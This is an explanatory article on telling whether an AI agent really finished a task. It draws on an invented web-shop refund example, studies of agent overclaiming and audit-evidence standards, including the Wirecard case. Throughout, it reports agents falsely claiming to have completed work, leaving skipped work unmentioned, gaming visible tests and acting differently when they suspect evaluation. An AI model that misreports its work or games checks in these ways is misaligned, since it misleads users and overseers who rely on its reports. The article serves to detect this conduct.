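# How to tell whether an AI agent has finished its task: evidence from the environment and evidence from the agent

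## What counts as evidence that an agent has finished

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or a payment interface. People give agents work that takes minutes or hours, and they seldom watch each step. When the agent stops, it leaves a message describing what it did, and they have to decide whether to accept the work. They can rely on what the agent wrote or check what the task left behind in files, databases and other people's systems.

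Take an invented web shop whose software rounds some refunds to the wrong cent. While the staff looked for the cause, 40 refunds went unpaid. The owner tells an agent to fix the bug, issue the 40 outstanding refunds and write a note on the cause. An hour later the agent stops and reports the following:

- It fixed the rounding bug.
- All 214 tests pass. (A test is a small program that runs a piece of the shop's code and compares the result with the expected one.)
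- 40 refunds went out.
- The refunds page shows the correct totals (screenshot attached).
- A card-network rule, which it cites, allows refunds this late.
- It read every customer complaint about refunds.
- The shop should change its refund policy.

This message is the agent's report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a report as the agent's complete account of its work at a given point, and a claim as a checkable statement within it. "All 214 tests pass" is a completion claim. The advice to change the refund policy is a judgement that no database record could confirm or refute.

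The model produces only text. When that text contains a request to run the tests or send a refund, the harness, the software around the model, executes the request and returns the result as text. The environment is everything the agent acts on, here the shop's code, database, payment provider and customers. The workspace is the part of the environment where the agent can write freely, here its own copy of the code and the surrounding folders. The transcript is the full sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and their results.

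An agent can report success when its task has failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", although the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. According to *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), the most widely deployed agent frameworks end a step when the agent's own output declares it finished, and the next step starts from there.

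### Agent-asserted and environment-generated evidence

Evidence is agent-asserted if the agent wrote its content or could have written it, as with the sentence "40 refunds went out." Evidence is environment-generated if something outside the agent's control determined its content. An example is the payment provider's own list of refunds, which the owner opens on the provider's site.

Evidence is agent-asserted if the agent could have written it, even if the agent did nothing dishonest. An accurate test log, for example, counts as agent-asserted if the agent could have edited the file, because a reader cannot tell by looking whether the log was invented.

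An agent can also wrongly report that it has finished without being dishonest. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that an agent generates its progress messages from its current context, the text available to it, and not from an independent measurement of the workspace. She relays one practitioner's account of an agent that resumed an interrupted job. It found a nearly completed task list and a clean working copy, ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete, but neither attempt had changed anything. The account is an anecdote, but it shows how an agent can summarize its context fairly and still be wrong about the code.

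*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between hard and soft evidence. Evidence is hard if a fixed procedure can accept or reject it by consulting an outside reference, with no access to the agent's internal state. It is soft if its support depends on the model having written something correct. This test is useful, but it allows only two categories. Suppose the web-shop agent writes three easy tests for its own fix, and the owner runs them again. The procedure is fixed and the result is real, but the agent chose what to test. This evidence falls between hard and soft, and describing it takes more than one question.

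### Four questions to ask of any artifact

Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that the risk is greatest when the workflow that benefits from a conclusion also generates or selects the evidence for it, as when a coding agent writes a repair and then the tests that the repair passes. Often the agent has to choose its own check. In the experiments in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), no harness showed the agent the criterion a grader would later use, so each agent had to invent its own. One agent compared images from a circuit design with images from its own model, but it held the circuit at one frame and advanced the model to another. It took the resulting difference of zero as proof that the two matched pixel for pixel.

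A check's value as evidence depends partly on who runs it. The agent can run a check in its own workspace, or the check can run on a machine the agent cannot access. Bhardwaj and colleagues call for a "gate", a checker that is separate from the worker and that the worker has no permission to alter. They note that the usual arrangement, a validation step stored alongside the work, depends on everyone following the rules.

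The value of a record as evidence that an agent has finished depends partly on who kept it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a design in which the agent's tools cannot reach the log store or the key that signs the log, and a transcript the agent can rewrite is not accepted as input. Records kept by the harness are better than those kept by the model, but they can also leave things out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a tamper-evident log that a harness kept about itself exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

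Genuine output can lose its meaning before it reaches the reader. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and untidy formatting, and kept only output lines containing the word "Checked". This left a line recording that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean," but the line showed only that a check had run, and a later run found a formatting error.

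These questions have different answers for three artifacts that could each support the claim that the shop's 214 tests pass. One is a run in continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds and tests submitted code on a separate machine.

| | Sentence in the report | Log file in the workspace | CI run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the check? | The agent | The agent, which picked the command and may have edited the tests | The shop's developers, if the agent cannot change the tests or the CI settings |
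| Who ran it? | Possibly nobody | The harness, at the agent's request; possibly nobody | The CI service |
| Who recorded the result? | The agent | The test program, in a file the agent can overwrite | The CI service, in its own storage |
| Who passed it on? | The agent | The agent, or the owner who opens the file | The CI service, if the owner looks there directly |

The answers in the table depend on the "if" clauses. If the agent's submission also deletes a failing test, the CI service still runs and records everything accurately, but the agent has chosen part of the check. If the owner reads the CI result as a line pasted into the agent's report, the owner is again relying on the agent's statement. The log can also depend less on the agent than the table shows. If the harness writes a copy of the test output to a place the agent cannot reach, the answer to the question about recording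 changes, though the agent still picked the command.

So the two kinds of evidence are the ends of a scale, and most artifacts lie somewhere along it. Dykstra also treats independence as a matter of degree. He argues that it need not be perfect to be useful, but that a second opinion has little value when both models have the same prompts, tools and data. He asks for more separation when the action is more consequential. By that reasoning, the owner can rely on the agent's own report more readily for the wording of the note on the cause than for the 40 payments.

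### False evidence, and true evidence that misses the claim

Evidence can mislead by being false. For example, the agent may write that 40 refunds went out when the provider accepted 37, or a log may record a test run that never took place. Evidence nearer the environment end of the scale protects against this, because the agent supplies fewer of the facts.

Evidence can be true without showing that the agent finished its task. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The tests had really passed, but the agent had uploaded the work to a different branch (a separate line of versions) from the one the user was waiting for, so it had not delivered the work. In another case, an agent uploaded a repair and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it described the older version,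 which was still running. The study found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 sampled reports, and many of these claims appeared alongside real edits and checks that had passed.

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, met the same problem while running agents at a commercial design company, where a deployment service once returned a standard HTTP success code before anything had changed on the target machine. The code showed only that the service had received the request. They now treat a local test, a CI pass, a completed build, an accepted deployment request and a health check as evidence for separate claims. They also count each result only for the exact version of the code that produced it, so a CI pass no longer counts after any change to the code.

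A stricter form of this idea lists the properties that each source of evidence can establish. Under the rules in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), the system rejects any item of evidence offered for a property that is not on its source's list. For example, a passing code test cannot show that a human authorised the change.

In the web shop, all 214 tests may pass even though none of them covers the rounding case, and even a perfect test suite can't show whether 40 customers received money. A screenshot can't establish this either. *EnvOS* (2026) describes how defective page-drawing code can make a screenshot display an updated value when the database transaction never occurred. The web-shop agent was editing refund code, so the refunds page could show correct totals even if no refund had been sent. Screenshots are still better evidence than the agent's claims, since a picture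 of the page is harder to get wrong than a sentence about it, and one verifier, described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), gives them precedence whenever the two conflict.

Some checks fail to test the agent's claim because they pass when there is nothing to examine, a problem Bhardwaj and colleagues call vacuity. For example, a check that no refund in the database has a wrong amount would pass if the agent had deleted the refunds. They distinguish vacuity from self-attestation, where the check is strict but the agent being checked supplied the value it examines. Requiring the refunds to exist fixes the vacuous check but not the self-attested one, which needs a value from another source, such as the payment provider.

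Calling an artifact "verifiable" is too vague. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends asking which property the evidence supports, by what mechanism, and under which assumptions about trust.

### How far a piece of evidence should move the checker

The weight of evidence has a standard measure, the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the task succeeded than if it failed. It tells the checker how to revise the odds of success:

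odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the task succeeded) / P(evidence if the task failed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents complete three in four jobs like the web shop's, so the odds of success are 3 to 1 before the owner sees any evidence. The sentence "all 214 tests pass" appears in 95 of 100 reports on successful jobs and 60 of 100 reports on failed ones. The ratio of those rates is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, so reading the sentence raises the odds to 4.75 to 1 and the probability of success from 75% to about 83%. A passing CI run is just as common after successes but appears after only 10 of 100 failures, and that lower rate is the only reason it is stronger evidence. Its ratio is 9.5, so if the owner sees a passing run instead of the sentence, the odds rise to 28.5 to 1 and the probability to about 97%.

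Evidence that is equally likely whether or not the agent has finished has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change our estimate, however impressive it is. The 225 passing tests, for example, would have passed whether or not the upload was misdirected. Some claims of verification appear to be equally uninformative. *Finding the Right Fit* examined 45 failed runs, 35 of which ended with a final report, and in all 35 reports the agent said it had verified every requirement. That claim cannot be more common in reports on successful runs, so its likelihood ratio in that sample is at most 1.

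A checker can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent given the outcome. In Jarmak's case of a resumed agent, the task list, the clean working copy and the inherited account of progress all agreed, but they all came from the same failed attempt, so the second and third added nothing to the first. She recommends checking the system that owns the state in question, which for the refunds is the payment provider.

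### Why agents come to produce what the checker accepts

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated criterion for a task but misses what the people who set it wanted. It is also called reward hacking when the criterion is a score that a system is trained or told to raise. Judging an agent by its own report allows both. Training makes behaviour that scores well more likely, so if a confident closing message earns a good score, the agent will tend to write one whether or not its work improves.

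Yang and colleagues describe how Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate what an agent's tools would return, learned to insert claims of success into its simulated results. These claims raised its scores from an automated judge without making the simulation more accurate.

It is harder for an agent to pass tests than to say it has finished, but it can still aim at the tests instead of the task. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests tried each feature alone, while a hidden set combined the same features, as real use would, and required nothing beyond the specification. Agents scored close to perfectly on the visible tests in nearly every case, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Runs with the coding agent Claude Code scored roughly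 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. The researchers count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad, since an agent that honestly failed to make its features work together would also show a gap. The cause hardly matters to the person accepting the work, because either way, passing the visible tests barely separated good programs from bad ones.

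Cheating can also take less work than doing the task. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, attempts to trick the grader used 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as honest work on the same task. None of those attempts earned the reward, which suggests that a well-guarded check can withstand attempts to cheat.

Gaming lowers the likelihood ratio by making the evidence more likely to appear when the task has failed. A check that separated good work from bad last year may do so poorly once developers have trained agents against it. Evidence keeps its value when the easiest way for an agent to obtain it is to do the task. In the web shop, that evidence is 40 entries in the payment provider's records, each with the right customer and amount.

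## How accurate agents' own reports are

The web-shop agent reported that it had read every customer complaint about refunds. The owner can't tell from the finished work whether this is true, because a note based on half the complaints would look much the same. The owner can find out from the transcript, because an agent has to call a tool to read a file. Several groups of researchers have compared agents' reports with their transcripts and found false or misleading claims often enough that an unchecked report is weak evidence.

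### Claims to have read everything

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test for overclaims, which are reports of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. In each of five scenarios, the agent received a folder of files to review and was asked for a short written result. The scenarios were a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure settings, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs and a plan drawn from a software team's backlog. Each folder held between 100 and 519 files that counted towards the score, and one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

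The prompts put no pressure on the agent to exaggerate and included a request to state the scope of its review. Every folder also fitted into the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model tested, so those agents had room to read everything.

The researchers used the results of an agent's tool calls to decide whether it had read a file. They identified the lines that occurred in only one file, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and extra spaces. A file counted as "touched" if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool result that the model could see. Listing the file's name in a directory did not count, nor did compiling the file without displaying it. Reading by subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of the work, did count. This rule is generous, because an agent that saw one line of a long file got credit for the whole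 file.

Each of the 12 models ran 20 times on each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched.

A language model then sorted these 774 incomplete reviews by comparing what each agent had delivered with the list of files it had touched. In 409 of them (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete. In another 213 (27.5%), it made no such claim but did not mention that the review was incomplete. The researchers call both groups misleading, for a total of 622 reviews (80.4%). In the other 152, the agent admitted that its review was incomplete. When the same model sorted every incomplete review eight times, it reached the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a misleading report was a false claim or an omission.

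In the most extreme example the researchers give, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions can be harder to spot. A GPT-5.6 model truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Models also differ in whether they tend to make false claims or omit what they skipped. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but it left the gap unmentioned in 65.9%, so checking only for false statements would rate it far too highly.

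Only 366 runs touched every file, so at most 366 claims of complete review could have been true, while 409 were false. Even if agents made the claim in all 366 of those runs, it was true less than half the time. The claim is therefore limited evidence of a complete review, with a likelihood ratio in this sample of at most 1 / 0.528, or about 1.9.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. This was mainly because agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, but only 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. However, their readers knew that the review was partial. All these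 percentages pool easy and hard scenarios, so the factor of 1.8 is a rough estimate of how much more agents miss when they falsely claim a complete review.

### What happened when agents had to delegate

Smyth and colleagues tested whether dividing up a long reading task helps, using six Claude and GPT models in 1,200 further runs. Agents had to use subagents in half the runs and were prohibited from using them in the rest.

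Delegation improved the work. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, out of 600 in each half. But the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. This rise came from the Claude models, since nearly all of the GPT models' incomplete reviews were already misleading without delegation.

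The counts give a fairer picture than either percentage alone. When delegation was required, misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, so a user was less likely to receive one. Reports that admitted a gap fell from 66 to 12, so an incomplete review almost never came with a warning. One possible reason is that the main agent knows about a subagent's work mainly through the subagent's own summary. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) says that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Like the web-shop owner, an agent that delegates has to decide whether to believe a report.

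### Reports from real coding work

The OverclaimBench scenarios are deliberately demanding. Simpler folders did not reliably produce overclaims, and the scenarios were refined mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. OverclaimBench warns against applying its rates to all agent work.

For ordinary work, the best evidence comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 reports that described work on a task. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool results that preceded it, and another verified the judgements. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those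 contained two or more. The researchers did not count claims as unfaithful when the records could not settle them, so the true share in this sample could be higher. The developers in SWE-chat had all chosen to publish their logs, and their habits may differ from those of a company's staff.

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the same researchers analysed a separate set of 339 claims. In each case the user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected it. They sorted these claims into four categories:

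- Overstated success accounted for 235 claims (69.3%). One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it alone, with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. The user tried it immediately and it hung.
- Misreported observations accounted for 45 claims (13.3%). An agent reported that the number of pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14. It had added four, which made ten.
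- Faulty technical explanations accounted for 42 claims (12.4%). A user asked why a tool's closing message was missing, and the agent explained that the tool does not print it in a trial run. The user then produced the output of a trial run that contained the message.
- Misattributed evidence accounted for 28 claims (8.3%). An agent uploaded a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR", meaning a pull request, a set of changes that a developer submits for inclusion in a project. The project had accepted that pull request more than an hour before the fix existed.

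The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because some claims fell into two categories. They cover only the false claims that users notice, which may not be typical. Users notice that a plugin hangs as soon as they start it, but a wrong explanation of a bug can go unnoticed for a long time, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of false claims than these figures suggest.

After a user challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than half an hour. These times include the agent's responses and tool runs, but not the user's reading and thinking between messages. They also include work the agent should have done in the first place, such as delivering a change to the right place, so a truthful report would not have saved all of that time. Users expressed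 dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other SWE-chat sessions.

Two larger field studies give lower figures. *How coding agents fail their users* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes it found, according to Smyth and colleagues. Tang and colleagues identified these episodes from developers' corrections and complaints, so the count excludes false claims that nobody noticed. Another group used a language model to screen 8,600 sessions, from SWE-chat and their own work, for agents that made their results look better than they were. They found severe cases in 1.8% of sessions. A case was severe if the agent's conduct was blatant and persistent, or if the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going live.

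### Why 2%, 37% and 80% do not conflict

These studies count different things, and they divide by different totals:

| Result | What the researchers counted | What they divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | Severe misrepresentation of success | All sessions in the 8,600-session screening |
| 22.58% | Inaccurate self-reports that a developer objected to | All episodes of misalignment found by Tang and colleagues |
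| 37.24% | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim, however minor | The 435 reports sampled by Yang and colleagues |
| 80.4% | False claims of a complete review, and silence about a gap | Only the incomplete reviews of Smyth and colleagues |

The 37% and the 2% come largely from the same collection of conversations, so different users or agents are unlikely to explain the gap. The figures differ mainly in how bad a claim has to be before it counts. For example, a report that gives the wrong number of to-do items is unfaithful, but the error would not count as severe.

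The 80% figure is high mainly because it excludes every run in which the agent touched all the files. Dividing the same 622 misleading reports by all 1,140 runs gives 54.6%, which is still well above 37%, as we might expect from tasks designed to be long and tedious.

The web-shop owner has one report and no reason yet to doubt it, so the most relevant starting point is 37%, the chance that something in the report is wrong. This is different from the chance that the job failed. If the owner learns that the agent skipped some of the complaints, the 80% becomes more relevant, because it measures how often agents fail to mention skipped work. The 1.8% is closer to the risk of a disaster, and an owner who hands over hundreds of jobs a year should expect a few disasters.

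### Training, lost context and plain error

False reports of this kind date back to at least April 2025, when Transluce, an AI research organisation, published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had claimed to have taken actions it never took. OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to training in which graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

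Developers now check for false reports of success themselves. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding traffic. These audits are useful, but each developer examines its own models, so they can't replace a test that gives different companies' models the same tasks.

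One explanation for inaccurate reports is that training rewards apparent success, as in the specification gaming described earlier. OpenAI's account of o3 is the most direct evidence for this. OverclaimBench also fits, because reading 240 proofs takes far more work than claiming to have read them. Smyth and colleagues also suggest a variant in which no grader is ever fooled. If training tasks are short enough that the model always does what it reports, training never separates doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only when a task becomes tedious. The first version would require graders to check the transcript, and the second would require longer training tasks. The researchers did not test either version.

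OpenAI reports that it reduced o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. This suggests that learning to admit that a task is impossible is not enough to make a model admit that it left a possible one unfinished. Nobody has tested the same models without this training, so it may still have helped.

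Lost context is a second explanation, and it probably accounts for some false reports in real work, as with Jarmak's resumed agent. An agent can also lose context when it condenses a long history to save space. Lost context explains much less on OverclaimBench, where the proprietary models had room for all the files. The benchmark also still counted a forgotten file as touched, so forgetting one could not turn an honest report into an overclaim.

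The third explanation is plain error, which clearly accounts for some cases. The agent that counted 14 to-do items had nothing to gain from the wrong number. In the proof review, Smyth and colleagues also gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the difference. In those runs it also claimed that every step had a justification, though the faulty step had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected.

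But simple miscounting can't explain most of the overclaims. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so whether an agent makes the claim seems to depend very little on how much it has read. If agents were just losing track of a few files, false claims would be much more common in nearly complete reviews than in reviews that had hardly begun.

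Agents' reports can also understate their progress. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, used tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks on which agents also falsely claim success. They required the agent to end each message with a tag naming the stage the task had reached, and compared the tag with the actual state of the simulation. Five of the systems they tested were least accurate in the middle of a task. Between 82% and 90% of the wrong mid-task tags named a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest marked the task complete too early. GPT-6 Astra's mid-task tags were all correct once the researchers had removed some surrounding formatting. After the task was complete, its tags were correct only 48.1% of the time, and all the wrong ones named an earlier stage.

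A one-word tag is much cruder than a report, and a model might reasonably wait for the customer to confirm before marking a case complete. Still, a model that always exaggerated its success would not make these mistakes. The other studies could hardly have found such errors, because OverclaimBench puts every run that touched all the files into one category, whatever the agent wrote about it, and users seldom complain that an agent did more than it reported. So the published figures probably make agents' errors look more one-sided than they are.

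All three causes probably operate, and rewarding agents for how their work appears probably accounts for much of what OverclaimBench measured. Only this cause readily explains why an agent's claim of completeness depends so little on how much it read.

### What the data cannot show about intent

None of these studies can show that an agent meant to deceive. A transcript shows what information the agent had and what it then wrote. When the two conflict, the agent may have set out to mislead, or it may have written its usual kind of closing message without consulting its own record. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim in a way that requires no judgement about intent. An agent's written reasoning can sometimes help, for example if the agent notes there that a test failed just before it reports success. But written reasoning does not always include what actually produced the answer, so the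 absence of such a note proves little.

Intent matters because it affects how well a test predicts behaviour elsewhere. A careless agent should behave much the same whether or not anyone is watching, while an agent that misleads on purpose might be more truthful when it suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Smyth and colleagues kept their prompts neutral for this reason, and point out that if agents overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching, the measured rates are too low.

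### Asking for a report that can be wrong

An agent may leave out something important because nobody asked. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports 55 runs in which Claude models passed a faulty test by writing code for that one case. The models disclosed this in all 55 runs when asked for a final report, but they had mentioned it unasked in only 2, mostly because they had written no visible text.

So asking for a report is worthwhile, but a general request is not enough. The OverclaimBench prompts also asked agents to explain the scope of their review, and four in five of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. One possible reason for the difference is that when the agent writes its report, the transcript contains the special case it added to the code but no similar record of a file it never opened. If that is right, an owner should ask directly what the agent left undone.

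For the web shop, the owner could replace "Are you finished?" with questions like these:

- How many complaints are there, and which ones did you not open?
- What reference number did the payment provider return for each of the 40 refunds?
- Which version of the code did the 214 tests run on? Did you change any test, or write code to satisfy a particular one?
- Which parts of the result have you not checked?

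Agents can report clearly what they have not checked. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, broke that number down by folder, and named 113 unread proofs as the main gap. It found two of the three defects, and its reader knew where to look next. Yang and colleagues recommend that every claim of completion include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it, and what remains unverified. For the plugin that hung, the agent would have reported that a test with a stand-in had succeeded but that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether such reports lead people to better decisions.

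The answers to these questions still come from the agent, which can invent a reference number as easily as it can write "40 refunds went out". But the owner can look the number up on the payment provider's site, and an invented one won't be there.

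## Ranking evidence by its source, as auditors do

Financial auditors check a company's claims against records that someone else keeps. They have to judge whether the company's accounts are true, but most of the evidence they see comes from the company, whose managers usually want the accounts approved. The profession has written rules about which sources deserve more trust, and most of these rules also apply to AI agents.

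### The reliability rules

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, divides the quality of evidence into relevance, which is whether it bears on the claim, and reliability, which is how far the auditor can trust it. It gives four general rules for reliability:

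- A knowledgeable source that is independent of the company is better than sources inside the company alone.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence that arrives through someone else.
- An original document is better than a photocopy or a scan, whose reliability depends on the controls over the copying.
- Information from the company is better when the company has effective controls over it, such as limits on who can change a record.

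ISA 500, the international counterpart, contains nearly the same list and adds that written evidence is better than spoken evidence.

All four rules apply to the web shop. The payment provider is an independent source, and the owner gets its evidence directly by opening the provider's site. The complete test output is an original, and the lines an agent selects from it are a copy. A log is internal information, with good controls if the harness stores it where the agent can't reach it and no controls if it is kept in the workspace.

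The rules can conflict. A bank statement that the company forwards to its auditor comes from outside, but the company could have altered it first. In June 2024, the PCAOB added a paragraph that requires the auditor to find out where the company got outside information that it provides electronically, and how the company handled it. The auditor must also test either the information for changes or the controls that should prevent them. According to the PCAOB (2025), this applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The IAASB (2026) published a draft revision of ISA 500 in August 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for late 2027, so the older ISA 500 still applies.

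When an agent pastes the payment provider's reply into its report, the reply is like a bank statement that a company hands to its auditor. The owner can treat it as an auditor would, by comparing it with the harness's copy or by ignoring it and asking the provider.

Under AS 1105, more evidence of the same kind can't make up for its poor quality. If the owner doubts the agent's statement that "40 refunds went out", a longer message listing 40 names adds very little until the owner checks the names against another source.

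### Why auditors require a statement they don't trust

At the end of an audit, managers sign a letter to the auditors. Under ISA 580, the letter must state that management has met its responsibility for the accounts, given the auditors all the relevant information and recorded every transaction. If management refuses, the auditors must decline to give an opinion on the accounts. Yet under the same standard, the letter is never sufficient evidence on its own for anything it covers. The PCAOB likewise says that answers from a company's staff can't support a conclusion by themselves.

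The letter is still worth requiring. For some matters, such as what management intends to do with a building, there may be little other evidence. Managers may also think harder about a statement when they have to sign it, and they can't later claim that nobody asked. But the signature does little to separate true accounts from false ones, because a dishonest manager will sign as readily as an honest one, who can also be wrong.

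An agent's report has much the same role as a manager's letter. The owner needs it because it lists the claims to check and may be the only convenient source for why the agent chose one repair over another. It is weaker than the letter in one respect, because a manager who signs a false letter risks prosecution and an agent faces no comparable penalty.

### Asking an outside party, and controlling the channel

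To check what management tells them, auditors use external confirmation, in which they write to a third party, such as a bank, and get a written reply. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* requires the auditor to choose the items to confirm, send the request directly and receive the reply directly. Otherwise someone at the company could intercept the request or change the answer. Warning signs include a reply that comes from an unexpected address, has no signature or shows no trace of the original request. If the third party replies to the company instead, the auditor must ask the third party to resend the reply directly to the auditor. Without a direct reply, the auditor has no confirmation.

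The current version covers fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. According to the Federal Register (2023), it was rewritten partly because the PCAOB had brought enforcement cases against auditors who failed to keep control of the process.

Several details of the standard are useful to someone checking an agent:

- A blank request, which asks the bank to fill in the balance, can be more reliable than one that asks the bank to agree with a figure. The web-shop owner should therefore look up which refunds the provider paid, and only then open the agent's list.
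- Silence is weak evidence. Some requests ask for a reply only if the figure is wrong, and the PCAOB does not accept these alone. A quiet week without complaints about missing refunds is evidence of this kind.
- Auditors may not send requests through an intermediary whose controls the company can override. The shop's own refunds page is such an intermediary, because the agent edited the code behind it.
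- For cash, the auditor can look at the account on the bank's secure website instead of writing a letter. The owner can do the same at the payment provider, with a login the agent doesn't have and without following a link from the report.

The auditor also has to consider whether the third party has a reason to give a false answer. A confirmation can arrive by the proper route and still be worthless if the person who wrote it was helping the company.

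### What Wirecard's auditors accepted

Wirecard, a German payments company in the DAX 30, the country's main share index, claimed to hold 1.9 billion euros in escrow accounts, where a trustee holds money on behalf of others. On 22 June 2020 it announced that the money was missing, according to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. Wirecard filed for insolvency the same week. Its former managers had said the accounts were for settling business with partner firms in countries where Wirecard had no licence. The money was supposedly at OCBC, a Singapore bank, until Wirecard told its auditors in late 2019 that the money had moved to the Philippines.

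The accounting firm EY audited Wirecard for a decade. From 2016 to 2018, it did not ask the bank OCBC whether it held Wirecard's money, according to a Financial Times investigation published in The Irish Times as *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. Instead, EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee, Citadelle, a small Singapore firm.

Citadelle's director, R Shanmugaratnam, issued 13 letters between March 2016 and April 2018 stating that his firm held more than 1.1 billion euros for Wirecard. The Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) reports that a court sentenced him to ten years in prison over the letters in January 2026. The court sentenced James Henry O'Sullivan, a British client of Citadelle who had instigated five of the letters, to six and a half years. Both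 men said they would appeal. Prosecutors quoted in Singapore Law Watch's *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard* said nobody disputed that the director knew the letters were false and wrote them for people outside his firm.

The court found that the trustee wrote the letters to keep his business relationship with O'Sullivan and two Wirecard executives. They would otherwise have been good evidence, because they came from outside Wirecard and a trustee ought to know what he holds. But a trustee who writes a letter whenever the company needs one is about as likely to write it when the money is missing as when it exists, so the letter's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

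A second Singapore firm sent letters to Wirecard. The Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024) identifies the man who signed them as the trustee's brother. An auditor who knew of the family connection would have had reason to doubt that the two firms were independent sources.

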